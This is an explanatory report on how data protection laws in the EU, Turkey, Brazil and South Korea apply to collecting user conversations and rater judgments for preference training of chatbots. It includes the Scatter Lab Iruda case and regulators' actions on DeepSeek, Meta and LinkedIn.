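# Data protection law and the collection of human feedback for AI alignment

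## How human feedback is collected and what the law asks

Companies train chatbots in two broad stages. A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection of writing. It then learns which answers people want. Users' conversations show what people ask a chatbot in practice, and paid raters compare its answers and pick the better one. Researchers count this second stage as part of AI alignment, the work of making an AI system do what its developers and users intend.

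Much of this material is personal, because users tell chatbots about their health, work and families, and raters' choices can reveal their own opinions. Personal data laws therefore limit what developers may collect, how long they may keep it, and whether they may reuse it for another purpose. The four relevant laws here are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Turkey's Personal Data Protection Law (KVKK, after its Turkish initials), Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) and South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA). All four predate chatbots of this kind, so regulators have had to apply general rules to an unfamiliar process.

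### From a prompt to a trained chatbot

Preference training teaches a model to produce the answers that people, or a model standing in for them, judge better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known template, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, which only continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. Contractors wrote example answers to some of the roughly 13,000 prompts in a first dataset, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.

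Next, raters ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A language model can produce several different answers to one prompt because it picks each word partly at random. Ranking is efficient because an ordering of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and the rater has to read the prompt only once. The comparison dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

Raters cannot judge every answer a model produces during training, so the developer fits a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would prefer. The usual starting point is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, apply it to people's choices between two answers. Calling the answers $a$ and $b$, it reads:

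$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $a \succ b$ means that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good answer $y$ is as a reply to $x$. Raising the constant $e$ (about 2.718) to the power of a reward gives a positive number, and $P$ is the resulting probability that the person picks $a$. This probability depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, about 73% when the reward for $a$ is higher by 1, and about 88% when it is higher by 2.

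Nobody observes the rewards themselves. The developer has only the choices, and adjusts the reward model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y_l$ the one the rater rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the model has the order wrong. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted the choices of raters they had learned from about 72% of the time, and those of other raters about 70% of the time. The raters themselves agreed with one another in about 73% of cases, so there was not much more to predict.

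The last step changes the chatbot. It receives prompts, writes answers, and gets a score for each from the reward model; training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

in which $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and answers, $\pi$ is the chatbot in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy of it from before this step, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. Without that penalty the chatbot would wander off to strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. For data protection, one detail of the InstructGPT set-up deserves notice. This step used about 31,000 prompts, all from users, and no human labels at all. A user's words can thus enter preference training without any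 rater having read them.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. For any reward function, mathematics gives the best possible chatbot under the objective above. They turned that relation around and wrote the reward in terms of the chatbot: $\beta \log\,(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the comparisons and the chatbot alone:

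$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Minimising this loss makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so, with the strongest effect where the chatbot currently ranks the two in the wrong order. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO). In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as the older method, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes its training as simpler and more stable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the version with a reward model as the standard one and DPO as one of several later variants.

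DPO takes less computing than the older method, but it needs the same records of a prompt, two answers and a choice. It trains the chatbot directly on these records, including any information about people they contain. In the older method, the records train the reward model, and the chatbot is then trained on answers it has just written.

### Conversations, clicks and ratings

The most realistic source of prompts is user conversations. OpenAI took most of the InstructGPT prompts from its Playground, a web page where customers tried out models, and showed those customers a recurring notice that it might train on their data. It left out data from customers who had built the model into their own products. It also capped the number of prompts at 200 per user, split the training and test data by user so that no user's prompts appeared in both, and filtered the training prompts for personally identifiable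 information. These precautions are sensible, but a company can only count and sort prompts by user if it keeps them linked to user accounts, at least until it has built the datasets. A filter for names and numbers also leaves in what people say about their lives, which may be enough to identify them.

User feedback, such as a thumbs-up, a correction or a request to try again, is a different kind of record. A retry produces two answers to the same prompt, which is nearly a ready-made comparison. A thumbs-up rates a single answer, so the Bradley–Terry formula cannot use it directly, although some newer methods, such as KTO, can. The click reveals little about the user by itself, but a developer cannot learn from it without the answer that prompted it, and so has a reason to keep the conversation too.

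Raters' judgments are the most expensive source of feedback. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They ranked answers, scored overall quality from 1 to 7, and ticked boxes to flag features such as violent content, harmful advice or moral judgment. OpenAI also asked them to infer what the user had wanted, which required reading the prompt closely, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the material could include sensitive topics. The ratings are also data about the rater. In *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023) treat each choice as a personal preference that needs protection.

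*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline training, which uses a fixed set of comparisons, from online training, in which the developer gathers new comparisons as the model changes. A company that trains online continually needs new conversations and ratings, so it can more easily promise to delete old ones than to stop collecting them.

### The legal vocabulary

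The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) supplies most of the terms that regulators elsewhere use. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A person can be identifiable indirectly, for instance through an online identifier or a combination of facts. Pseudonymised data, which can be tied to a person only with additional information kept separately, remain personal data for whoever has that information. A conversation stored under a random number is therefore still personal data for a company that can match the number to an account.

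The controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and it carries most of the duties. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a training text for data protection professionals, describes the provider of a language model as the likely controller for the personal data in its training set. A rating company that follows the provider's instructions is a processor. It needs a contract that binds it to those instructions, commits its staff to confidentiality, and requires it to delete or return the data when the work ends. If it uses the conversations for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use.

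A controller needs a legal basis for everything it does with personal data. The GDPR lists six, and private developers mostly rely on three: consent, necessity for a contract with the person, and legitimate interest. Consent has to be specific, informed and freely given, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The other three bases cover legal obligations, vital interests and public tasks.

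A controller that has a legal basis must also respect purpose limitation, which forbids reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Unless the person consents or a law provides for the new use, the controller has to assess compatibility by considering the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person and the safeguards in place. This matters for preference training because people talk to a chatbot to get an answer, and the developer then wants to use the exchange to train a model. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* gives the similar example of a company that fine-tunes a customer-support model on earlier support conversations, which needs either the customers' consent or another suitable basis for the further use. Under data minimisation, the controller may process only the data it needs for its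 purpose, and under storage limitation it may keep them only for as long as it needs them. The GDPR sets no specific retention period, so the controller has to set one, or criteria for determining it, and tell people what it is.

People can ask for a copy of their data (the right of access), and the controller normally has a month to respond. They can object, for reasons relating to their own situation, to processing that relies on legitimate interest, and the controller must then stop unless it shows compelling reasons that override theirs. They can demand erasure in some cases, including when the data are no longer necessary, when the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis applies, or when the processing was unlawful.

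Stricter rules apply to special category data, which cover health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data that identify a person. Article 9 prohibits the use of these data unless one of ten exceptions applies. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but legitimate interest and contract are not. This creates a difficulty for any service where people can type whatever they like, because they may include special category data.

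A developer that sends data outside the European Economic Area must rely on a decision by the European Commission that the destination protects data adequately, on safeguards such as standard contractual clauses, or on a narrow exception. If a company operates across several EU countries, the regulator in the country of its main EU establishment becomes the lead authority and heads the case. The GDPR also covers companies with no EU establishment if they offer services to people in the Union. These companies have no lead authority, so each national regulator can act against them.

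### The three-part test for legitimate interest

Consent is hard to collect from everyone whose data might appear in a training set, and developers mostly prefer to rely on legitimate interest. The French data protection authority, CNIL, expects it to be the most common legal basis for developing AI systems (*Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests*, 2026). The fullest EU-wide account of what it requires is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. The Irish regulator requested the opinion. The legitimate interest test has three parts, and a developer has to pass all of them.

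It must first have an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Developing a conversational agent to assist users can qualify, so this requirement is rarely an obstacle. However, CNIL warns that an interest as vague as "providing new services to its users" will carry little weight later in the assessment.

The processing must then be necessary. The EDPB asks whether the processing would achieve its purpose and whether there is a less intrusive way to do so. If the developer could reach the same goal with a model that involves no personal data, using personal data is not necessary. The case against using personal data in preference training gets stronger as synthetic data and AI feedback (judgments made by a model instead of a person) improve. The amount of data must also be necessary. A developer may have good reason to study real conversations but not to keep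 all of them.

Finally, the developer must balance its interest against the interests and rights of the people concerned, and most of the disagreement is about this step. The outcome depends largely on what people could reasonably expect. Chatbot users know that they are dealing with an AI system and have a direct relationship with its developer, which favours the developer. But the EDPB holds that a line in a privacy policy does not by itself create an expectation, and it distinguishes processing that adapts the service to one user from processing that changes it for all customers. CNIL gives the example of an online coaching platform that wants to train a chatbot on its clients' exchanges with their coaches. Those clients expect confidentiality, so the platform needs their consent. People bring similar troubles to chatbots, but a chatbot is not a human coach, so it is debatable how far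 the example applies.

Safeguards can change the outcome of the balancing test. The EDPB suggests replacing real names with invented ones, leaving time between collection and training so that people can exercise their rights, and letting users opt out without giving a reason. Such measures count only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires of the developer.

EU governments want to settle part of this in legislation. On 21 October 2026 they agreed a negotiating position on a package of changes, which the Council of the EU presents as simplification in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to the German news site KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would state expressly that developers may rely on legitimate interest to process personal data for building and running AI. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments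 would leave the definition of personal data unchanged. None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow.

### Four statutes side by side

Turkey's *Personal Data Protection Law* (2016), like the Brazilian and Korean statutes, resembles the GDPR in outline. The entries below come from the articles of each law, except for the current Turkish fine.

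| | GDPR (EU) | KVKK (Turkey) | LGPD (Brazil) | PIPA (South Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal bases** | Six, including consent, contract and legitimate interest (Art. 6) | Explicit consent or one of seven other conditions, including contract and legitimate interest (Art. 5) | Ten, including consent, contract and legitimate interest (Art. 7) | Consent or another listed ground, including contract and a legitimate interest that clearly outweighs the person's rights (Art. 15) |
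| **Sensitive data** | Explicit consent or another listed exception (Art. 9) | Explicit consent or another listed exception (Art. 6) | Specific, prominent consent or a listed exception (Art. 11) | Separate consent, or a statute that requires or permits the use (Art. 23) |
| **Objection and deletion** | Objection to use under legitimate interest (Art. 21); erasure on listed grounds (Art. 17) | Erasure once the reason for use has ended (Arts. 7, 11); objection only to an adverse result of solely automated analysis (Art. 11) | Objection to unlawful use without consent; deletion of excessive or unlawfully used data, and of data used with consent (Art. 18) | Deletion (Art. 36); request to suspend use (Art. 37) |
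| **Maximum fine** | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Art. 83) | 17,092,242 lira in 2026 (Art. 18) | 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per infringement (Art. 52) | 3% of total turnover, as amended in 2023 (Art. 64-2) |

All four laws accept legitimate interest as a legal basis for processing ordinary data, but not sensitive data. The right to object varies much more. Users in the EU can object to training that relies on legitimate interest. Turkey's law gives users no equivalent right. They can contest an automated result that goes against them, but training a chatbot on their conversations may produce no such result.

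The fines differ by orders of magnitude. The law firm Gen Temizer's *2026 yılında KVKK kapsamındaki İdari para cezası tutarları güncellendi* explains that Turkish fines rise every January with an official revaluation rate, which was 25.49% for 2026. The software vendor SearchInform's *KVKK 2026 Updates* (2026) puts the resulting maximum at just over 17 million lira, which is well under a million euros. For a large developer, the more serious threat in Turkey is the data protection board's power to halt the processing.

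### One rated conversation

Suppose a woman in France tells a chatbot that she has multiple sclerosis and can work only half-time. Her friend Marc owes €9,000 and has asked her for a loan, and she wants to know whether to help him. She dislikes the answer and presses "retry". Weeks later the developer, whose main EU establishment is in Ireland, selects the exchange for preference training. It removes her name and sends the prompt and both answers to a rating company outside Europe, where a contractor marks the second answer as better. The GDPR applies throughout, and the Irish regulator would be the lead authority.

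| Record | Whom it concerns | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Her message and the chatbot's first answer | The user (illness) and Marc (debt) | Notice, legal basis, Article 9 for the illness |
| Account log with user number, time and network address | The user | Legal basis, minimisation |
| The retry, with the second answer | The user, and Marc if the answer mentions him | Purpose limitation |
| The copy for the rating company | The user and Marc, while anyone can still identify them | Processor contract, transfer rules, minimisation |
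| The contractor's choice, scores, comments and worker number | The contractor, and the others if a comment repeats their details | Notice to the contractor, separate legal basis |
| The training entry: prompt, preferred answer, rejected answer | The user and Marc | Legal basis for training, Article 9 for the illness |
| The reward model and the retrained chatbot | Anyone whose data someone could extract | The EDPB's test of whether a model is anonymous |

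When the developer collects the data, it must tell the user its purposes, legal basis and storage period. A contract with her could be the legal basis for answering the question, but it does not cover the information about the illness, because Article 9 has no exception for contracts. The developer therefore needs explicit consent or another exception for that information, even before any training. The user breaks no data protection rule by discussing Marc, since the GDPR exempts purely personal activity, but the exemption does not extend to the developer. In principle the developer should inform Marc within a month that it holds data about him. It probably does not know who he is, and the law waives the duty where informing someone is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, provided the developer protects his interests in other ways.

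Rating a conversation uses it for a new purpose and shows it to a new reader, so the developer has to justify that purpose and decide how much the contractor needs to see. To judge advice about a loan, the contractor needs to know that the user earns little and that her friend is in debt. The contractor could manage without Marc's name, the exact sum and probably the diagnosis, so data minimisation favours removing or altering them. The developer needs a processor contract with the rating company, and can send the text abroad only under an adequacy decision or with safeguards. The contractor also becomes a data subject, since rating creates a work record that either company may use to check speed and agreement with colleagues.

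The user has more control than Marc over whether the developer can train on their data. The developer cannot rely on legitimate interest to use the record of her illness, so it must either get her explicit consent or remove the illness from the record. Debt is not on the Article 9 list, so the developer can still use Marc's data on the basis of legitimate interest if it passes the balancing test. The EDPB names financial data among the highly private kinds whose use may seriously affect people, which counts in Marc's favour in that test. But Marc never used the chatbot and will not hear about the test, and the user cannot consent for him.

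The conversation may now be stored in the user's account history, the developer's logs, the rating company's systems and the training set, and each copy must be justified. If the user withdraws her consent, the training already done remains lawful, but the developer must erase the records unless another basis covers them, and must notify the rating company of the erasure. Marc has the same right to erasure where its grounds apply. To use it, he would have to learn of the conversation and supply enough detail for the developer to find him in it, since the developer need not gather extra information just to identify him.

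The trained models are the hardest copies to deal with. CNIL concedes that guaranteeing people's rights over a trained model is complex, if not technically impossible. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant, and regulators have to judge this case by case. A reward model that outputs only a score gives an attacker less information than a chatbot that writes sentences. If the chatbot can still produce the story of Marc's debt in a form that identifies him, the model still holds his data even after the conversation has been erased from every server.

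## South Korea: Scatter Lab and the reuse of private messages

In April 2021 South Korea's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), penalised the start-up Scatter Lab for using people's private messages to build a chatbot. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* calls this the first time the PIPC applied the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) to an AI system. People had supplied the messages to get relationship advice, so most of the argument was about purpose limitation, as it is for developers who train on user conversations.

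### From relationship advice to a chatbot

Scatter Lab ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love, where users submitted conversations from the messaging app KakaoTalk and received advice about their relationships. Kim reports in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that the company's dating-advice app was downloaded 2.3 million times in Korea, and that Scatter Lab had advertised that its collection of 10 billion KakaoTalk conversations powered its AI.

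Between February 2020 and January 2021, the company used messages from both apps to develop and run Iruda, a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Iruda attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month. Scatter Lab trained the model on about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 app users, an average of more than 15,000 messages per user. It also put about 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a response database. Iruda replied by selecting one of these messages, so people chatting with it read sentences that real women had written to someone else.

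The company had not deleted or encrypted the names, phone numbers and addresses in the training messages. According to Kim, the misuse became known when Iruda began including app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers in its answers. Users had also complained about Iruda's racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. The PIPC opened its investigation on 12 January 2021.

### The regulator's findings

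Scatter Lab maintained that its users had consented. According to Park (2021), in *인공지능채팅 서비스의 개인정보보호법 위반으로 인한 제재처분 사례 분석*, a case note in a Korean law journal, the privacy policies of the two apps included the words "new service development", and the company treated logging in as agreement to those policies.

The PIPC did not accept this as consent. In its view, users could not have foreseen from those three words that their KakaoTalk messages would be used in a chatbot, and could hardly have agreed to a new service that might reveal their conversations to others. The arrangement limited people's control over their data and exposed them to harm they could not predict. The PIPC therefore found that Scatter Lab had used the messages beyond the purpose it had collected them for.

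Kim also objects that Scatter Lab never asked the other person in each conversation. Someone who had never heard of Science of Love could end up in the training data because a partner had uploaded their chat. These people are in the position of Marc, the friend in the earlier example whose debt a chatbot user described, except that the company held their own words. None of the violations Jo lists in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* is specifically about them.

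Scatter Lab collected data from children under 14 without the consent of a parent or guardian, which PIPA requires. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the number at more than 200,000 children across the two apps and Iruda, none of which checked users' ages at sign-up. The company also processed information about people's sex lives without separate consent, an obvious risk for an app that reads couples' messages. It kept the data of users who had closed their accounts, and neither destroyed nor separately stored the data of users who had been inactive for over a year.

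The PIPC also objected to Scatter Lab's publication of 1,431 KakaoTalk messages, which the company had posted alongside AI models on GitHub, a code-sharing site, from October 2019 to January 2021. Scatter Lab had removed surnames, but the messages still contained 22 first names and 34 names of districts or neighbourhoods, along with people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. PIPA forbids companies from including information that could identify someone when they share pseudonymised data, and the PIPC held that these details could identify people.

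The PIPC found eight violations, imposed 103.3 million won (about $92,900) in two sanctions of 55.5 million and 47.8 million won, and ordered Scatter Lab to correct the violations. Its chair, Yoon Jong-in, acknowledged that even the experts it consulted had disagreed. The sum was small for a case on this scale. Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026) explains that the law at that time tied the largest penalties to revenue related to the violation. Since 2023 the calculation has started from total revenue, and the company has to prove which part is unrelated to the violation.

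### The damages judgment

Users also sued. Kang reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* in January 2021 that about 300 people would join the suit at first. PIPA does not provide for class actions for damages, so a judgment benefits only those who sue, although press reports call the suit a class action.

The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the plaintiffs on 12 June 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that the company had not obtained clear and meaningful consent. It also rejected Scatter Lab's two main arguments, which were that the messages were sufficiently pseudonymised and that training the model was scientific research for which it needed no consent.

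PIPA allows a company to process pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research or keeping records in the public interest. Scatter Lab therefore had to show both that it had pseudonymised the messages and that its purpose was on that list. Hogan Lovells' summary gives the outcome but not the court's detailed reasons. The regulator's findings help explain why the pseudonymisation defence failed, since a message that still contains a name and a phone number is not pseudonymised.

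The court's rejection of the research defence is harder to explain. Park had read the exemption as covering the development of new services, so a commercial aim did not obviously rule it out. The court may have rejected the defence because Scatter Lab went well beyond research by running a public chatbot that sent users' actual messages to strangers. If so, a developer that only trains a model on properly pseudonymised conversations would have a better argument than Scatter Lab did. If the court instead held that training a commercial chatbot is never scientific research, the exemption would be of little use to the industry.

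The awards ranged from 100,000 won (about $73) to 400,000 won per person, according to Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. PIPA allows up to 3 million won without proof of financial loss. If 300 people had each received the highest award, the total would have been 120 million won, slightly more than the regulator's penalty. Paying all 600,000 users the lowest award would have cost 60 billion won. Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July 2025, and the appeal appears to be pending.

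### What carries over to preference training

For Iruda, Scatter Lab used the messages both as examples of how people write to each other and as a stock of ready-made replies. Neither use is preference training, which needs comparisons between answers and involves no database of replies. A preference-trained chatbot composes its answers, so it may repeat a user's words by accident, but its developer does not set it up to do so.

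The same reasoning about consent applies almost unchanged to chatbots. Users learn no more from a phrase such as "improving our services" than Science of Love's users learned from "new service development". They cannot tell from it that a paid rater may read the conversation or that the exchange may end up in a training set. The PIPC still takes this view of consent. When it fined TikTok and Apple a combined 10.558 billion won in July 2026, it held that consent is invalid if users do not clearly understand what will happen to their data, as Financial News' *Targeted Ads Hidden Behind “Mandatory Consent”* (2026) reports.

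The argument about purpose is weaker when a developer uses conversations to improve the same chatbot that people were talking to. Scatter Lab moved messages from an advice service to an entirely different product with a different audience. According to 방 (2026), in *[디엘지 law 인사이트] 개인정보를 활용한 AI 학습, 반드시 동의가 필요할까?*, a legal column, clients preparing AI services most often ask whether they may train on what users type, and their aims range from improving answers in an existing service to building a completely new one. Iruda is at the new-service end of that range, and a company that trains its next chatbot on conversations with the current one is somewhere in the middle.

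Park describes a difficulty that applies to any collection of conversations. A company often does not know what it will build when it gathers text, and getting new consent from users later is hard. It therefore writes a vague purpose into its terms, which makes the consent invalid. The company can pseudonymise the text instead, but finding and removing every personal detail in free text is close to impossible, and the company cannot easily tell how much removal is enough. Park argues that the authorities should not punish a company that misses something without intent or gross negligence.

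In 2025 the Supreme Court ruled on the case of a daycare director who had watched security footage to see whether teachers were using their phones, and had then passed on the findings orally. Chambers reports that the court counted this as using the footage beyond its original purpose, because "use" includes extracting information from personal data and using the result. A rater who reads a conversation and records which answer is better also extracts information from it, so on this interpretation a developer could hardly defend itself by claiming that it had used only the scores.

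Developers also have more to lose than Scatter Lab did. The payment company Kakao Pay had passed data on some 40 million users to Alipay, which used it to build a customer-scoring model. In January 2025 the PIPC fined the companies involved and ordered Alipay to erase the model, a step that the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes as putting South Korea ahead of Europe. Sung (2026), in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*, reports that a Seoul court upheld Kakao Pay's fine of about 6 billion won in June 2026 because users had not consented. The PIPC could issue the same kind of order against a reward model trained on unlawfully reused conversations, and the developer would then lose the ratings it had paid for as well as the conversations.

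### The PIPC and today's chatbots

The PIPC began inspecting large language models with the Korea Internet & Security Agency in November 2023. In March 2024 it issued recommendations to six companies, which MLex's *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft among AI firms asked to improve privacy measures* (2024) lists as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Naver and Wrtn. The PIPC concluded that the companies generally met the basic requirements of PIPA, but asked for several changes, including removing resident registration numbers and similar identifiers before training.

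The finding closest to preference training concerned human review, discussed in detail in the section on ChatGPT. According to Asia Economy's *Can AI Company Employees See My Conversations with the Chatbot?*, the PIPC confirmed that reviewers read users' questions and the chatbot's answers, and turn them into datasets for training and for improving the service. Users were unlikely to know this and might enter sensitive details or whole emails. The PIPC recommended that companies say clearly that people may read the conversations, with sample notices for the sign-up page and the input screen. It also asked for an easier way to delete what users had entered. The reported recommendations did not include separate consent for the review.

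A second round of inspections, which ended in June 2024, covered AI-based services. The translation service DeepL had trained on text that users entered and had let people review it, without clearly disclosing either practice. Asia Economy's *Gaebowi Recommends Information Processing Improvements to AI Operators* reports that DeepL corrected this during the inspection, so the PIPC made no recommendation. The PIPC did advise SK Telecom, whose assistant transcribes and summarises phone calls, to keep the transcripts for as short a time as possible and to de-identify them more thoroughly.

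The PIPC responded more firmly to the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports the PIPC's finding that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to four companies in China and the United States without telling the users or getting their permission. DeepSeek had sent the text of their prompts to Volcengine, a cloud provider affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it needed the transfers to improve its interface and security, but the PIPC replied that this did not require sending entire prompts. The same data minimisation argument would limit what a developer may send to a rating company.

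DeepSeek also trained on what users typed, without properly explaining this or letting them refuse. It added an opt-out on 17 March 2025 and stopped the prompt transfers on 10 April. It submitted a revised privacy policy and introduced age checks. On 24 April the PIPC announced that DeepSeek should also delete the prompts it had already transferred and find a legal ground for any future transfers. This was formally a recommendation, though newspapers called it an order, and it would become binding only if DeepSeek accepted it within ten days.

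In the Iruda case in 2021, the PIPC insisted on explicit consent. In 2025 it objected that DeepSeek gave users too little information about training and no way to opt out, and an official said the company would meet Korean legal standards if it carried out the measures. The PIPC seems to accept that a company may train on conversations with its own chatbot if it tells users and lets them refuse. The Iruda decision still applies to the reuse of messages from an unrelated service.

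An opt-out is useful only to people who can find out about the training, and in the PIPC's latest review of privacy policies, generative AI scored lowest of the seven sectors for readability and accessibility. Asia Economy's *Generative AI Privacy Policies Found Lacking* (2026) reports the results, which the PIPC announced on 4 March 2026. Foreign companies scored 28.3 points for the appropriateness of the content, compared with 44.6 for Korean companies. Some policies named no legal basis, were vague about how long the company kept data, or referred to recipients only as "partners". Some apps showed the policy only after a login or several steps.

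Eleven companies, including Scatter Lab, attended the meeting at which the PIPC presented these results. The PIPC promised revised guidelines and a new assessment in 2027. According to *업무 위탁 개인 정보, AI가 학습했다면 위법 소지...활용 범위 명확히 해야* (최, 2026), its guidance now asks providers to state whether they train on what users type and how users can refuse. As of December 2026, OpenAI may use conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts to improve its models, and Google may train on some conversations with the consumer version of Gemini, but both let users turn this off. Both companies offer these products worldwide, so the settings are weak evidence that the Korean recommendations had an effect.

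The settings also leave out people whose data someone else enters. 최 describes an analysis by the law professor Cho Soo-young of companies that enter customer enquiries or job applications into an outside AI service. If the provider keeps the text to improve its own model, it is no longer acting only for the company, and the customer's consent or another legal ground is necessary. The customer has no account with the provider and so has no setting to change. Cho advises companies to rule out training in their contracts.

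### Pseudonymisation and the right to refuse

Korean law may be moving towards wider reuse without consent, and one route is the exemption that Scatter Lab failed to use. The PIPC published revised guidelines on pseudonymised data on 31 March 2026. Min explains in *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use* that pseudonymisation in South Korea can itself allow use without consent for research and the other permitted purposes, whereas in the EU it only supports a legal basis that the developer must establish separately.

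Individuals have limited power to prevent this. Mobile phone customers asked their providers to stop pseudonymising their data for such purposes, but the providers refused, and in 2025 the Supreme Court sided with them. According to Chambers, the court held that the right to have a company suspend processing does not cover pseudonymisation, because pseudonymisation reduces the risk of identification and the legislature wanted to encourage the use of data. A chatbot developer that pseudonymised conversations for genuine research could presumably rely on the same ruling, but it would still have to find every identifying detail in free text, the problem Park described.

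The other route is legitimate interest. *AI 시대 개인정보 미래는?* (박, 2026) reports proposals from November 2026 to recognise it more broadly, provided users can refuse, and to replace the separate rules for collecting data and passing it on with a single set of rules for processing. The proposals would give opt-outs like DeepSeek's a firmer legal basis. They would have done little for people whose partners uploaded their messages to Science of Love, because those people did not know there was anything to refuse.

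## The European Union: Meta, the Irish regulator and training by opt-out

South Korea may be moving towards training by opt-out, which large companies already practise in the EU. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has trained its language models on Europeans' data since May 2025. It relies on legitimate interest rather than consent, so people who do not want their data used have to object. Meta's main EU establishment is in Ireland, so its lead authority is the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), which has the same role for many other large technology companies.

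### Meta's pause and restart

In March 2024 Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) that it planned to train its language model on public content that adults across Europe had shared on Facebook and Instagram. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), the DPC raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan in June. In September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for an opinion, hoping for a single European answer. The EDPB issued Opinion 28/2024 in December. Meta then revised its proposal, the DPC and the other national regulators commented on it, and training began on 27 May 2025.

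Most of the safeguards the DPC obtained concern telling users about the training and letting them object. Meta notified all users in 2024 and 2025, gave them more time before training started, and explained how to make old posts private. It simplified its objection form, made it work inside the apps and across Europe, and kept it open for more than a year. Meta also agreed to de-identify data and to filter its datasets and the model's output. It updated its legitimate interest assessment and its assessment of whether training was compatible with its original purpose for collecting the posts. The DPC required a report, due in October 2025, on how well these measures worked.

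These measures help account holders most. Users can object or make their own posts private, but a person described in a friend's public post cannot change that post's settings.

The DPC's statement is about public posts and does not mention conversations with Meta AI, the company's chatbot. Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train on these too, including the questions people ask, but not on people's private messages to friends and family. Conversations with the chatbot are more useful for preference training than posts are, because they record both a request and an answer. The safeguards suit them less well, since users can remove a post from the training data by making it private, but a chatbot conversation was never public, so users have to rely on the objection form.

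Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, tried to stop the training before it started. On 23 May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused an interim injunction. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and found no less intrusive method that would be equally effective, since training needs large amounts of data that nobody can reliably anonymise in full. The court gave weight to Meta's plan to use only public data, which search engines could also find, and to users' ability to object or make their posts private. This was a preliminary assessment in urgent proceedings, and its reasoning about public data does not apply to chatbot conversations.

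LinkedIn took a similar route. According to LexisNexis (2025), it told the DPC in March 2025 that it intended to train generative AI on its European members' data. After the DPC's recommendations, it narrowed the plan, explained it better, protected minors and offered an opt-out. The DPC did not approve the plan, and the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* notes that the regulator has found neither Meta's nor LinkedIn's training compliant. Both companies can train because nobody has stopped them, a weaker position than having a decision in their favour.

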